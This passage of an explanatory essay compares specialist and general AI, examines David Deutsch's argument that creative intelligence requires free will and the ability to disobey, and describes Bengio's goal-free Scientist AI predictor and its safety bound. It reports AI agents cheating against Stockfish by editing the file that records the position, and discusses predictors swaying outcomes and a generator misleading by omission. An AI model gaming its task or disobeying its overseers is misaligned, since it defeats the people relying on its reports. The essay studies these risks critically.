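of the points, or fewer than two in a hundred games.

Eight general language models played a knockout chess tournament in August 2025, and they were much weaker than Carlsen. OpenAI's o3 won, and Carlsen guessed that it was playing at a rating of about 1200, the level of a casual club player. One of the other models lost games because it couldn't produce a legal move in four attempts. The general models of late 2026 are much more capable and have probably improved at chess too, but o3 was more than 2,000 rating points behind Stockfish. A dedicated engine is very likely still far ahead of any general model that has to choose its moves unaided.

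The weakness seems to come from the training rather than the type of network. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, on 10 million chess games annotated by Stockfish. It played fast online games at grandmaster level without searching ahead. It could do nothing except play chess, so the same type of network can become a generalist or a specialist depending on what it learns from.

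AlphaZero is a similar case. Its learning method was fairly general, and with it AlphaZero also mastered shogi (Japanese chess). But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network was as narrow as Deep Blue.

### Protein structures

In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict the shapes that proteins fold into from their amino acid sequences. Laboratories have already worked out these shapes but not yet published them. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. It beat other specialised methods by a wide margin. The result shows how good a specialised system can be, but not whether it would beat a general language model, because none took part.

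AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its designers removed some of the protein-specific machinery so that it could cover more tasks. It is a broader specialist than AlphaFold 2, but it still can't identify which protein is worth studying.

General models tend to use specialised systems rather than compete with them. In the Virtual Lab, a project led from Stanford University, language-model agents designed small antibodies against new variants of the coronavirus. The agents discussed the approach and chose the tools, which included a version of AlphaFold. The researchers then tested 92 designs, and two looked especially promising against recent variants. The tools could not have planned the project, but without them a general model would have had trouble judging the antibodies' shapes.

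### The mathematics olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the best-known mathematics contest for school pupils, who get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In 2024 two specialised DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of that year's problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

The terms were generous to the systems, because people first translated the problems into formal languages they could work with, and some solutions took up to three days. AlphaGeometry 2 needed only 19 seconds for the geometry problem. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of the year, which only five pupils managed, but the systems solved neither of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

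In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested a general language model on that year's olympiad problems. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the pupils' time limit. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. The olympiad's own coordinators marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

Two specialised systems that write formal proofs, Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover, matched the general models by solving five of the 2025 olympiad problems, although Seed-Prover needed extra time. The general models had the advantage of needing no extra days and no translation of the problems into formal language. The two kinds of system also overlapped. AlphaProof was built around a language model, and Google had given its general model extra training on proofs and some advice on olympiad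 problems.

Since then, general models have moved on from school contests to proving famous open conjectures. When a proof has a formal version, they still rely on one specialist, a program such as Lean that works only with formal mathematics, to check every step.

### One capacity, a bundle, or both

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to gain more than generalists as AI improves. Chess fits this prediction, and protein structure probably does too, but Olympiad mathematics so far doesn't.

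One reason may be how self-contained each task is. A chess position holds everything a player needs to know, and the rules never change. An olympiad problem may call for any of hundreds of ideas, and a solver who can read ordinary language can learn from everything that mathematicians have written. Similarly, human savants excel at calendar calculation and music much more often than at law or diplomacy. But the contests were not controlled experiments. Companies have spent far more on general models than on systems specialised in mathematics, which may be why the general models caught up. A fair test would give both kinds of system the same computing power.

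The best evidence for a single capacity in AI is that a bigger model with more training gets better at law, medicine and arithmetic together, without anyone adding a module for each. Size is close to Jensen's version of g, which is a property that affects every ability rather than an ability itself, but engineers can measure size directly.

Some improvements help with certain tasks but not others, which is evidence that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities. More reasoning time greatly improves a model's performance on text puzzles but barely changes how well it reads images.

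These findings can both be true because a factor analysis and an exam measure different things. A factor analysis picks up only differences between models, so it misses any weakness they all share. Suppose every model did brilliantly at algebra and badly at counting mugs, but the models that were better at algebra were also slightly better at counting mugs. The analysis would find a strong general factor, even though every model was much worse at counting mugs than at algebra.

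Tools also make test scores harder to interpret. Krakauer compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to testing a literate person who may not write anything down. An AI agent that plays chess badly can download the chess engine Stockfish or write its own. (In early 2025, Palisade Research told several agents to beat Stockfish, and some cheated by editing the file that recorded the position.) An agent that can find or build its own specialists for many kinds of task has a general ability that its chess rating doesn't measure.

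## The case that creative intelligence requires free will

An AI agent that downloads a chess engine to help it win has found a specialised program on its own, but somebody else set its task. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch argues that nothing confined to other people's tasks could be generally intelligent, however many of them it could do. Deutsch founded the theory of quantum computing, and his view of knowledge comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. He had made much of the same argument in *Creative Blocks*, an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) posted in shortened form.

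### The argument in six steps

1. People reach new explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. They do not derive explanations from data.
2. Aims are ideas too, so a thinker can criticise and improve them like any others.
3. Nobody can tell in advance which ideas the solution to a problem will need.
4. An aim that the thinker cannot question closes off part of the space of ideas, and the solution may lie in that part.
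5. A creative thinker must therefore choose its own aims, and its own standards for judging ideas.
6. A thinker that chooses its aims may reject the ones other people give it, so it must be able to disobey.

Deutsch illustrates the argument with chess. He says every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing designed one in 1948 has come from further narrowing the program's search to moves likely to achieve its one goal, winning. A general mind could also learn to win at chess, but it could refuse to play, stop trying to win halfway through a game because another line looked more interesting, or invent a new game. In Deutsch's view, the chess program plays well because it can't consider any of these alternatives.

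### Free will without randomness

For Deutsch, a creative thinker could be a deterministic program, so his view doesn't require a gap in the laws of physics. If the program used random numbers, engineers could replace them with random-looking numbers from a fixed rule without making it less intelligent. But he does require that nobody could prove, without running the program, what it will never think given its starting state.

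This kind of unpredictability can't be all there is to free will. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. So some programs that understand nothing are unpredictable in much the same way.

Deutsch goes further in *The Deutsch Files II*, an interview with the investor Naval Ravikant. His example of free will is Einstein's discovery of general relativity, which he says was not implicit in the Big Bang, or even in Einstein's brain, until Einstein created it. He considers picking a random number between 1 and 100 the opposite of free will. General relativity was unpredictable because it solved a problem that nobody else saw in quite the same way.

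This seems to conflict with determinism, since in a deterministic world the state of the universe in 1815 determined what Einstein would write in 1915. Deutsch answers that an account of the physical causes can leave out the explanation. Suppose someone arranges dominoes so that one of them will fall only if a certain number is not prime. We could follow every collision, predict correctly that the domino will stay standing, and still not know that it stands because the number is prime. In the same way, tracing the atoms in Einstein's brain would leave out the reason for the theory, which is that it solved the problem.

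This is close to the functional account of free will but stricter, because Deutsch would not count a system as free if it could only pursue its operator's goal. He admits that he cannot fully explain free will, and says only that it is intimately connected with creating explanations. If the two were the same thing, the claim that creativity requires free will would be true by definition and uninformative, so the claim about aims is the one worth testing.

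### Guesses without a will

Suppose you see a stranger cutting a groove in a piece of wood. You think it is equally likely to be a decoration or a channel for water. The stranger then packs the groove with dry kindling, which you would have expected with a probability of 0.1 if the groove were a decoration and 0.01 if it were a channel. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, says that the probability of a decoration is now

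$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.01}\approx0.91$$

But the stranger is making a fire, which was not on your list, so the formula has made you more confident of a wrong answer. Deutsch argues that Bayes' rule can only be used to choose among existing guesses or adjust them, so something else has to supply new ones. AIXI, the ideal agent in Legg and Hutter's theory, avoids the problem by starting with every computable guess, but no finite mind can do that.

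This part of the argument is sound, but it doesn't yet involve a will, since evolution, which has no will, also creates new things by trial and error. Deutsch says in Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024) that the pterodactyl's ability to fly existed nowhere until it evolved. He adds that evolution has to move in small steps, each of which must leave a living animal, while an engineer can propose a completely different tail for an aeroplane in one sentence. Explanations can therefore reach designs that evolution can't, but it doesn't follow that the engineer must have chosen to work on aeroplanes.

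One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Creative blocks* objected that creativity must be some form of search. Deutsch accepts this in the broadest sense, but says the search has no predetermined objective.

### Whether a fixed aim gets in the way

In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch imagined somebody in 1900 asking how to produce as much electricity as people would want in 2000. Nobody would have said the answer lay in the uranium atom. A machine from 1900 that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

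Pinker agreed that such a machine's knowledge would have to be unlimited, but asked why its goals would have to be unlimited too. Deutsch replied that the machine would have to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, and would need values to do so. Unless it could change those values, he argued, it would eventually reach a dead end.

The reply doesn't really answer Pinker, because all three options are ways of making electricity. The machine could switch from steam to sunlight, and change how it judges which research is promising, while still wanting only electricity. It could even consider the idea that electricity isn't worth having, just as an atheist can work out what follows from a religious doctrine. A fixed aim would stop it from acting on that idea but not from considering it. Deep Blue can't consider such ideas mainly because it can't represent anything except chess.

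Deutsch has a better argument available, which is that some discoveries come only to people who care enough about something to study it before it looks useful. The physicists who discovered radioactivity in the 1890s were not looking for a way to generate electricity. A machine whose only goal was to generate electricity would have had little reason to spend years on faint rays from uranium when it could have been improving steam turbines. Similarly, the imaginary chemist gave up on charging speed to study the failing batteries.

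Still, a machine with a fixed aim doesn't have to pursue it directly at every step. Even the crude learner that Legg and Hutter rank above Deep Blue takes a random action one time in ten. Designers could reserve part of a machine's time for investigating anything surprising, or build a thousand machines with different fixed aims and let them share their results. One of those machines might well study uranium. Together they would have many aims without any machine choosing its own, and Deutsch gives no reason to think this would work less well.

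His closest thing to historical evidence is the very slow progress of prehistoric people. He thinks they had creative minds for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing, because their cultures trained them so thoroughly to conform that they all had the same aim, to get the rewards and avoid the punishments. We know too little about prehistoric childhoods to check this. Even if it is true, it is a problem for his argument, because he also says these people learned their languages and crafts by creative guessing, so they would have been creative all that time with aims that hardly varied. The story better fits a weaker claim, that people with narrow aims seldom use their creativity for anything new.

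### Whether people choose their deepest aims

In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, Deutsch says that a gardener keeps guessing what the garden should be while working on it, rather than starting with a fixed idea. That is true of most interesting work. But the gardener may want the same thing throughout, a beautiful place to sit, and change only their idea of what would be beautiful.

Another of his examples has the same weakness. In Patel's *David Deutsch*, he describes relatives who had to migrate to a very alien place and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Their wants had changed, but presumably because they still wanted things they had always wanted, such as a living and somebody to talk to.

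People sometimes act against very strong inborn wishes. A hunger striker, for example, refuses food for the sake of a cause. But to reject one aim, we seem to need another to judge it by, and we can then ask where that other aim came from. Either these questions go on forever, or they end with something the person never chose, such as a liking for company.

Deutsch could reply that no aim is the deepest. Perhaps people judge each of their aims by the others, and over time can replace them all. A club can change in this way if its committee elects a new member whenever an old one leaves. After 30 years none of the founders may be left, although the committee never replaced everyone at once and no outsider ever picked a member. This is a believable account of how people's aims change as they grow up, and it gives Deutsch the kind of freedom he needs without an endless regress. But it doesn't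 show that having one permanent aim would make someone less creative. A physicist who could never stop caring about the truth would not obviously be a less creative physicist.

### Disobedience

Deutsch thinks that present AI is not an early stage of artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Siskin's summary of one of his talks, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, "Qua computer program, AI is the opposite of AGI." An ordinary program has a testable standard for successful output, and engineers improve the program by making it meet that standard more often. An AGI would have no such standard, because it would decide for itself what to try to do. Deutsch calls the ordinary program a "Totally Obedient Moron" and an AGI a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application".

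Deutsch told Sana that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast, though he thinks they are going in almost the opposite direction from AGI. In December 2025, he still said in The Spectator's *David Deutsch* that AGI was nowhere near.

His account of progress fits Deep Blue much better than later systems. AlphaZero improved as its developers removed human input, and language models improved partly by training on more kinds of text. A chatbot can decline a game of chess, play for an amusing position or make up a new variant. The remaining difference is that it usually does these things only when someone asks it to.

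Disobedience is hard to test for. Deutsch imagines a compulsory school subject in disobedience, with an exam at the end of term, where pupils might earn extra credit by not turning up. A program that refuses orders because its training rewarded refusal is still doing what its trainers wanted. Deutsch concludes that building an AGI will require giving up the method of training a program to meet a testable objective.

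The paradox shows that refusal on cue is poor evidence of a will. Breaking rules isn't much better evidence. The AI agents that edited a file to beat Stockfish cheated because they were still trying to win, not because they had lost interest in winning.

But Deutsch's conclusion about training goes too far, and his own account of human origins is a counterexample. Natural selection has one fixed criterion, success in leaving descendants. Deutsch thinks creativity evolved because it helped our ancestors pick up their elders' knowledge. Their descendants used it to invent contraception. He also considers repeating the process with simulated apes, and his main objection is that it would cause vast suffering. So a process with a fixed objective can produce a mind that doesn't share that objective.

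Being able to disobey is also different from wanting to. Deutsch told Pinker that a creative system can't be obedient, but his argument shows at most that it could refuse. Many inventive people could quit their jobs but never do. Pinker suggested that a machine might depart from its instructions while looking for a new melody or a cure without craving freedom elsewhere, and the six steps don't rule that out.

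### Lovelace, Turing and originality

In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built, could not originate anything. She said it could only do what people knew how to order it to do.

Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He answered the claim that machines never do anything really new by asking who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from something a teacher planted. He also rejected the claim that machines never surprise us, saying that they often surprised him and that people who doubt this tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often have little idea of what was going on inside it.

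Surprise is a low standard, though, since a machine can surprise us just because we miscalculated what it would do. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a harder test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). A program passes if it produces something by a process it can repeat, which rules out hardware faults, and its designers can't explain how it did so, even with plenty of time and full knowledge of what they built. Brutus, a program by Bringsjord and Ferrucci that wrote short stories about betrayal, fails because they could explain how it produced them.

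They connect this kind of originality with agent causation, in which a person starts a new chain of events without any earlier event causing them to. This libertarian idea of free will is much stronger than Deutsch's. His free thinker could be a program running on an ordinary computer, but an ordinary program does only what its earlier states make it do.

Whether a program passes the test depends on what counts as an explanation. If a list of every arithmetical step is enough, no program can pass. If people have to be able to follow the explanation, today's language models pass with almost any paragraph they write, including dull ones. A better tool for looking inside a model could also make the model fail later, even if its output stayed the same. This suggests that the test measures the designers' understanding more than the program's originality.

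Agent causation doesn't help explain creativity either. If Einstein's understanding of the problem led him to general relativity, his earlier thoughts caused the discovery in the ordinary way. If nothing in his earlier thinking led him to it, he found it by extraordinary luck.

### Altman's test and what could count against Deutsch

According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Deutsch discussed quantum gravity with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025. A theory of quantum gravity would reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, and physicists have sought one for about a century. Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, found such a theory and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would show general intelligence. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO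 Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it...* objected that such a model might not be good at anything else.

In a comment quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch said that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", which is a different test from breadth. In his view, human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" rather than turning prompts into output. A mind that chose to work on quantum gravity could have chosen something else.

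Language models, however, have trained on many accounts of why scientists fell in love with their subjects, and could produce a moving story whether or not it was true. People also give sincere but mistaken accounts of their own motives. The story would be much stronger evidence if it matched a record of which problems the model had taken up and dropped, and whether a user or a training target had pointed it towards physics. Engineers could also test the story in a way nobody could test Einstein's, by running the model again from the same starting point with a different prompt.

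The AI systems that proved famous conjectures in 2026 didn't choose their problems in this sense, because people had posed them long before. A model that found a theory of quantum gravity because a physicist told it to would be a harder case for Deutsch than the one Altman described. Deutsch could say that the model was free to refuse and happened to comply, or that it had not created an explanation. If he could always give one of these answers, no success by an obedient machine would count against his view.

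Deutsch accepts that he can't prove his view. He told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of what it is, and he expects the first sign of AGI to be such a theory rather than a machine. But his view does predict that a thinker with a fixed aim will sooner or later get stuck.

Suppose researchers gave many copies of a capable AI system the same unexplained findings from several sciences. Half the copies could drop a problem and change their aims as they liked. The others could use any method but would have to keep their original aim, and the researchers would check this. Deutsch would probably object, since he regards shackling the thoughts of an AGI as slavery. Judges would have to agree beforehand on what counted as a new explanation and how many years to wait, because "sooner or later" sets no deadline. If the copies with fixed aims kept up with the others in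 every field, that would be strong evidence against Deutsch. His argument would gain the evidence it now lacks if those copies stalled while the others made discoveries by pursuing questions nobody had given them.

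## The case that understanding can exist without a will

Deutsch thinks a creative mind must be free to change its aims. People who disagree may be making either of two claims, and an argument for one doesn't necessarily support the other.

The weaker claim is that a mind's intelligence doesn't determine what it wants. Nick Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that a mind of almost any intelligence could want almost anything for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine could want nothing except more paperclips. The thesis concerns which minds are possible and doesn't address how hard it would be to build a machine with a particular goal.

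The stronger claim is that a mind could understand the world without having any goals. This doesn't follow from the weaker claim that intelligence can work with any goal. Intelligence might still need some goal, just as a letter can be sent to any address but needs one to be delivered.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects even the weaker claim for assuming an absolute separation between the knowledge an agent uses to reach its goals and the values that determine which goals are worth pursuing. Classical decision theory assumes this separation by using independent variables for an agent's beliefs and preferences. A convenient assumption in a model is little evidence about real minds. But even if knowledge and values are entangled in every animal, engineers might still be able to separate them.

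The most direct way to establish the stronger claim would be to build a system that understood a great deal without wanting anything. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is the most detailed plan for such a system.

### How Scientist AI would work

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares the system with the laws of physics, which have no preference for one outcome over another. A good simulation of those laws would predict where a falling rock will land without favouring any spot. Bengio wants the same indifference in a system that can also answer questions nobody can settle by simulation, such as whether a new drug will work.

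Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a combination of goals, available actions and intelligence. They want to make a system as intelligent as possible while limiting its actions and removing its goals.

Ordinary language models are a poor starting point because they learn by imitating text that people wrote for a purpose, and they may pick up the purposes along with the facts. Scientist AI's designers would therefore rewrite the training data so that most sentences record what someone said. For example, the false sentence "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would become the true sentence "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth." Only direct measurements, proved theorems, the outputs of computer programs and the like would remain plain statements of fact. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, the system would learn more about the people making them,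 without having to treat the claims as true.

This leaves very few plain facts about subjects such as politics or psychology. To compensate, when the data contain a claim, the system has to estimate how likely it is to be true as part of explaining why someone made it. The designers hope the system will learn from mathematics and science what a statement of fact means, and apply this to everything else. Asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio picked this one, because the meanings of statements nobody can check might drift. "The drug is safe" might come to mean something closer to "most doctors would say the drug is safe".

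The estimator, the part of the system that gives probabilities, is a neural network that starts with random settings and so almost certainly has no coherent goal. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that Bayes' rule would give each statement after starting from a very broad range of hypotheses and accounting for all the data.

The estimator is trained only on a fixed set of past data, and it is never rewarded or penalised for the consequences of its answers. The designers call this consequence invariance. It rules out reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and gets rewards for good results. It also rules out releasing several versions of the network and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out best. Engineers can add later events to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary records.

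A second component, the generator, proposes hypotheses and arguments for the estimator to evaluate. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the generator to be neutral. They compare the arrangement to proof checking, in which a reliable checker can use proofs from an untrusted prover.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose the chemist with the failing batteries asks the system whether cells made without the additive would survive 500 charges. The supplier's leaflet appears in the data as "the supplier said in 2025 that the additive is harmless". The laboratory's own readings appear as measurements, and they show corrosion inside the failed cells.

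The generator produces two explanations, that the additive causes the corrosion and that damp got in during assembly. It also has to include the hypothesis that the additive is harmless, because the supplier claimed it was.

Suppose the estimator gives a probability of 0.6 to the additive being the cause, 0.3 to damp and 0.1 to something else. It also estimates that cells without the additive would survive with probability 0.9 in the first case, 0.2 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The answer is the weighted average:

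$$0.6\times0.9+0.3\times0.2+0.1\times0.5=0.65$$

Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the same estimator to calculate how much more likely some specified harm would be if the answer were released rather than withheld. If the increase is above a limit set by people, the system gives no answer. The guardrail should easily allow an answer to the battery question but block one about building a bomb.

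The system gives the chemist the figure of 65 per cent and the explanations behind it, but it doesn't then request that someone open another cell and check for damp. Most human scientists would want to know which of two theories is right when both fit the past data equally well, but Fornasiere and colleagues say the system averages over both and has no drive to find out.

### The 2026 safety bound

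The starting network has no coherent goal, and the training target is meant to have none either. But training might still produce a dangerous network somewhere in between. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, proved a limit on the probability of this:

$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

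They call the estimator a "predictor". Designers first specify a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering.

If we sort all the networks that training might start from into bands of networks with about the same training score, R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

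The proof takes only a few lines. If no band is more than one-millionth dangerous, all the bands together can't be either. The hard part is showing that the two terms are small.

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot badly harm 100 people, it might have to misjudge 100 crucial moments in each person's conversations. If 1 per cent of the networks in a band make any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction making all 10,000 is

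$$0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$$

Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and say the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the illustration is persuasive almost entirely because it assumes the mistakes are independent. A single misconception, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once, and the fraction might then be closer to one in 100. The errors that language models made on Google's exam of easy questions also clustered far more than independent errors would. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a misconception would conflict with many other things the system had learned, so training would penalise it. That is plausible when the data contain a lot of information about the subject. If the data support the misconception, the bound doesn't protect against it, because the bound only concerns departures from the Bayesian posterior.

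C_bad is harder to judge. Bengio's example from Go shows why rarity isn't enough protection. If only one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play has a chance of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. AlphaZero still learned to win because its training rewarded winning. Scientist AI's protection therefore depends on training that doesn't reward harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that such training could favour dangerous networks only by accident, but they have not shown how strongly it could favour them. If training multiplied a fraction of 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ by 10¹⁹'⁹⁹⁸, the bound would be 1 per cent.

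The argument also assumes that nobody has rigged the data or the starting hypotheses, and that an ideal predictor would be safe with the guardrail in place. The second assumption could fail even if each answer were acceptable on its own, because many small risks can add up to a large one.

Bengio and colleagues are open about what they haven't shown:

- They have not established that R_shell is small for any particular harm, and nobody can calculate either term directly. Finding many dangerous networks in one band would refute a low estimate, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm it.
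- They specify what the rewritten data must be like, but don't provide a finished method for producing them.
- Their argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, trick questions, or several predictors interacting.
- The network might also hold beliefs that it can't express in language, which would be hard for anyone to detect.

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the paper, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but also says that the case rests on assumptions and isn't an absolute guarantee.

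### Harmless goals

The theorem limits danger but does not show that a predictor has no goals. A predictor that slightly preferred sunny days, and nudged its answers accordingly, could count as safe.

Consequence invariance is closer to what the stronger claim needs, but a predictor could have this property and still have some goals. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a counter that moves one step left or right along a number line. The predictor forecasts each step, and the forecast affects which way the counter goes. The set-up is symmetrical around 0, so an invariant predictor has to treat positions on the left as mirror images of those on the right. If b(z) is its bias towards moving right from position z, then

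$$b(-z)=-b(z)$$

This stops the predictor from steering the counter to 5, since it would have to push right from both 2 and −2. But it could steer the counter to 0 by pushing left from 2 and right from −2. Consequence invariance therefore excludes goals that favour one of two symmetrical outcomes, but not goals that treat both alike. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Experiments

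The July paper contains no experiments. Earlier in 2026, Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that LawZero planned two kinds. In the first, researchers would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same underlying data. In the second, they would take a larger existing model and continue its training with the new data and objective. The second approach is much cheaper and would produce a more capable system, but the mathematical guarantees would no longer apply.

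Both kinds need to show that honesty improves without a loss of ability. An early obstacle, Bengio reported, was that a little further training on anything lowered the benchmark scores of most of the open models LawZero tried. He suspected that their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. If so, a drop in scores after Scientist AI training wouldn't necessarily mean that the model had become less capable.

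Bengio also expects the system to reason better than current models, because it has to break its arguments into statements the estimator can check. The planned comparisons could test this too.

### Whether agents learn better

People were debating whether to build AI without goals long before Scientist AI. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as a model for what he called tool AI. The software works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the route and then drive the car along it. Karnofsky thought a very capable AI could remain a tool in this sense, with no reason to trick anyone.

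The writer Gwern Branwen replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be better than tools even at thinking. A system learns more from the same effort if it can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next.

Suppose a battery fails above some charging current, and the charger's dial has 1,000 settings. A researcher who can choose each test after seeing the last result can find the exact point of failure in ten tests by starting in the middle and halving the range each time. A researcher who has to fix the whole list of tests in advance needs 999 to be sure of finding it.

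Branwen adds a proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it does better whenever acting helps. Branwen notes that this assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act. The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it doesn't show which is easier to build.

Branwen's idea of an action is broad enough to include a network's attention mechanism, which gives some words in a sentence more weight than others. This weighting doesn't require a preference about what happens in the world, so it is weak evidence that thinking needs a will. Choosing experiments is better evidence, because the chooser has to favour learning over not learning.

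Bengio accepts that experiments matter but treats deciding what evidence to collect as a separate problem from making the best prediction with the evidence available. A good predictor can help with that decision by estimating how much each experiment would reveal. For the failing batteries, a test is useful only if the additive theory and the damp theory predict different results. Separate code could then pick the most informative experiment that the guardrail classifies as safe.

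This seems a good answer to whether understanding needs a will. The halving procedure is a few lines of code, and the network that interprets the results needs no preference about which test comes next. But Branwen is right that a system would learn less if nobody chose its experiments. In Bengio's scheme, the preference for learning comes from the code around the estimator or the people using it.

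### Whether anyone would want a tool

Branwen's other argument is economic. Users of a map want to reach their destination, so a machine that takes them there is worth more than one that gives directions. Keeping a person in charge also slows decisions. If a human check takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed.

AI companies' plans support this. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the companies are trying to build agents because customers want them. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think that superhuman results may be possible without agency, but that economic pressure favours agents. Their co-authors include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose formal definition of intelligence applies only to agents with goals.

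A tool AI might even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent, without wanting to become one. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources its owner has. The AI itself may be the most powerful of those resources, so the best plan could be to turn it into an agent. To recommend this, the tool would only need to answer the question accurately.

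These arguments are about what people will build, so they don't count against the possibility of understanding without a will, but they do make it less likely that a pure predictor would remain one. Bengio's answer is to sell companies a predictor that checks each action their agents propose. This would roughly double the computation needed if the predictor had to be as capable as the agent, though he thinks a specialised guardrail could be smaller.

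### Where the new ideas come from

The objection most relevant to creativity is that the designers have only moved the will involved in creative thinking to the generator, not removed it. The estimator can only judge hypotheses, so somebody or something has to think of them first. Fornasiere and colleagues say the separation lets them keep the estimator neutral without giving up "the power of free creative thought", which they assign to the generator. The July paper goes further and places "any required agency (e.g., for creative thought)" outside the predictor.

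The move could also affect the answers. Suppose the generator in the battery example left out damp. A perfect estimator would still give 0.65, because it would allow for unlisted causes. A weaker one might treat the remaining possibilities as the only ones and give 0.59/0.7, or about 0.84. The design includes a generator because real estimators are not perfect. A generator with an aim of its own might therefore mislead the estimator by leaving things out, without stating anything false.

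The designers reply that the generator has to put its explanations into plain language, so people can inspect them, and any dangerous aim would have to show up there or as a pattern of errors that training penalises. They also reply that a generator can be useful without being trustworthy, as long as its output has to get past the estimator. This second reply is convincing when the danger is that the generator makes a bad argument, but less convincing when the danger is that it leaves an argument out.

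None of this proves that the generator must have a will. It needs some way of favouring promising hypotheses, but natural selection favours some designs over others without wanting anything. So far, though, Scientist AI makes a better case that a system without goals could judge ideas than that it could come up with them.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose nearly everyone trusts a system's election forecasts. If it gives a candidate a 90 per cent chance, donors and volunteers rush to help, and the chance becomes 90 per cent. If it gives the candidate a 10 per cent chance, they give up, and the chance falls to 10 per cent. Either forecast would be accurate, so a system built only to forecast accurately could still sway the election.

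A system trained to make accurate predictions about the future would benefit from making the world easier to predict, and Bengio points out that the world would be much easier to predict if everyone were dead. He thinks earlier proposals for question-answering AI ran into this problem because they assumed training would reward future accuracy. Scientist AI's training rewards only its fit to existing data, so changing the world would not increase its reward.

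The system still has to choose between 10 and 90 per cent. An answer q is consistent if it remains correct after the system has announced it:

$$q=Q(y\mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde Q=q))$$

Here Q is the estimated probability of the event y, x is the background information, and "do" means we suppose the system announces q. The estimator trains on questions of this form for many values of q, and its training never rewards one value over another. When several answers are consistent, separate code picks one using a rule that people wrote and can check, such as choosing the safest.

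This removes the estimator's incentive to influence the election, if the estimator can correctly work out how each announcement would affect the result. Fornasiere and colleagues call that an open problem. Whoever writes the rule for choosing between the answers may still affect who wins.

### A predictor inside an agent

Bengio has always presented Scientist AI as a system without goals, but in the 2026 interview he said this had given some people the wrong impression, because the predictor could also be the core of an agent. For each possible action, a program would use the predictor to estimate the probability of achieving the user's goal without causing harm, then take the action with the highest probability. Critics had called the ease of this conversion a danger, but Bengio now sees the conversion as the next stage of the research.

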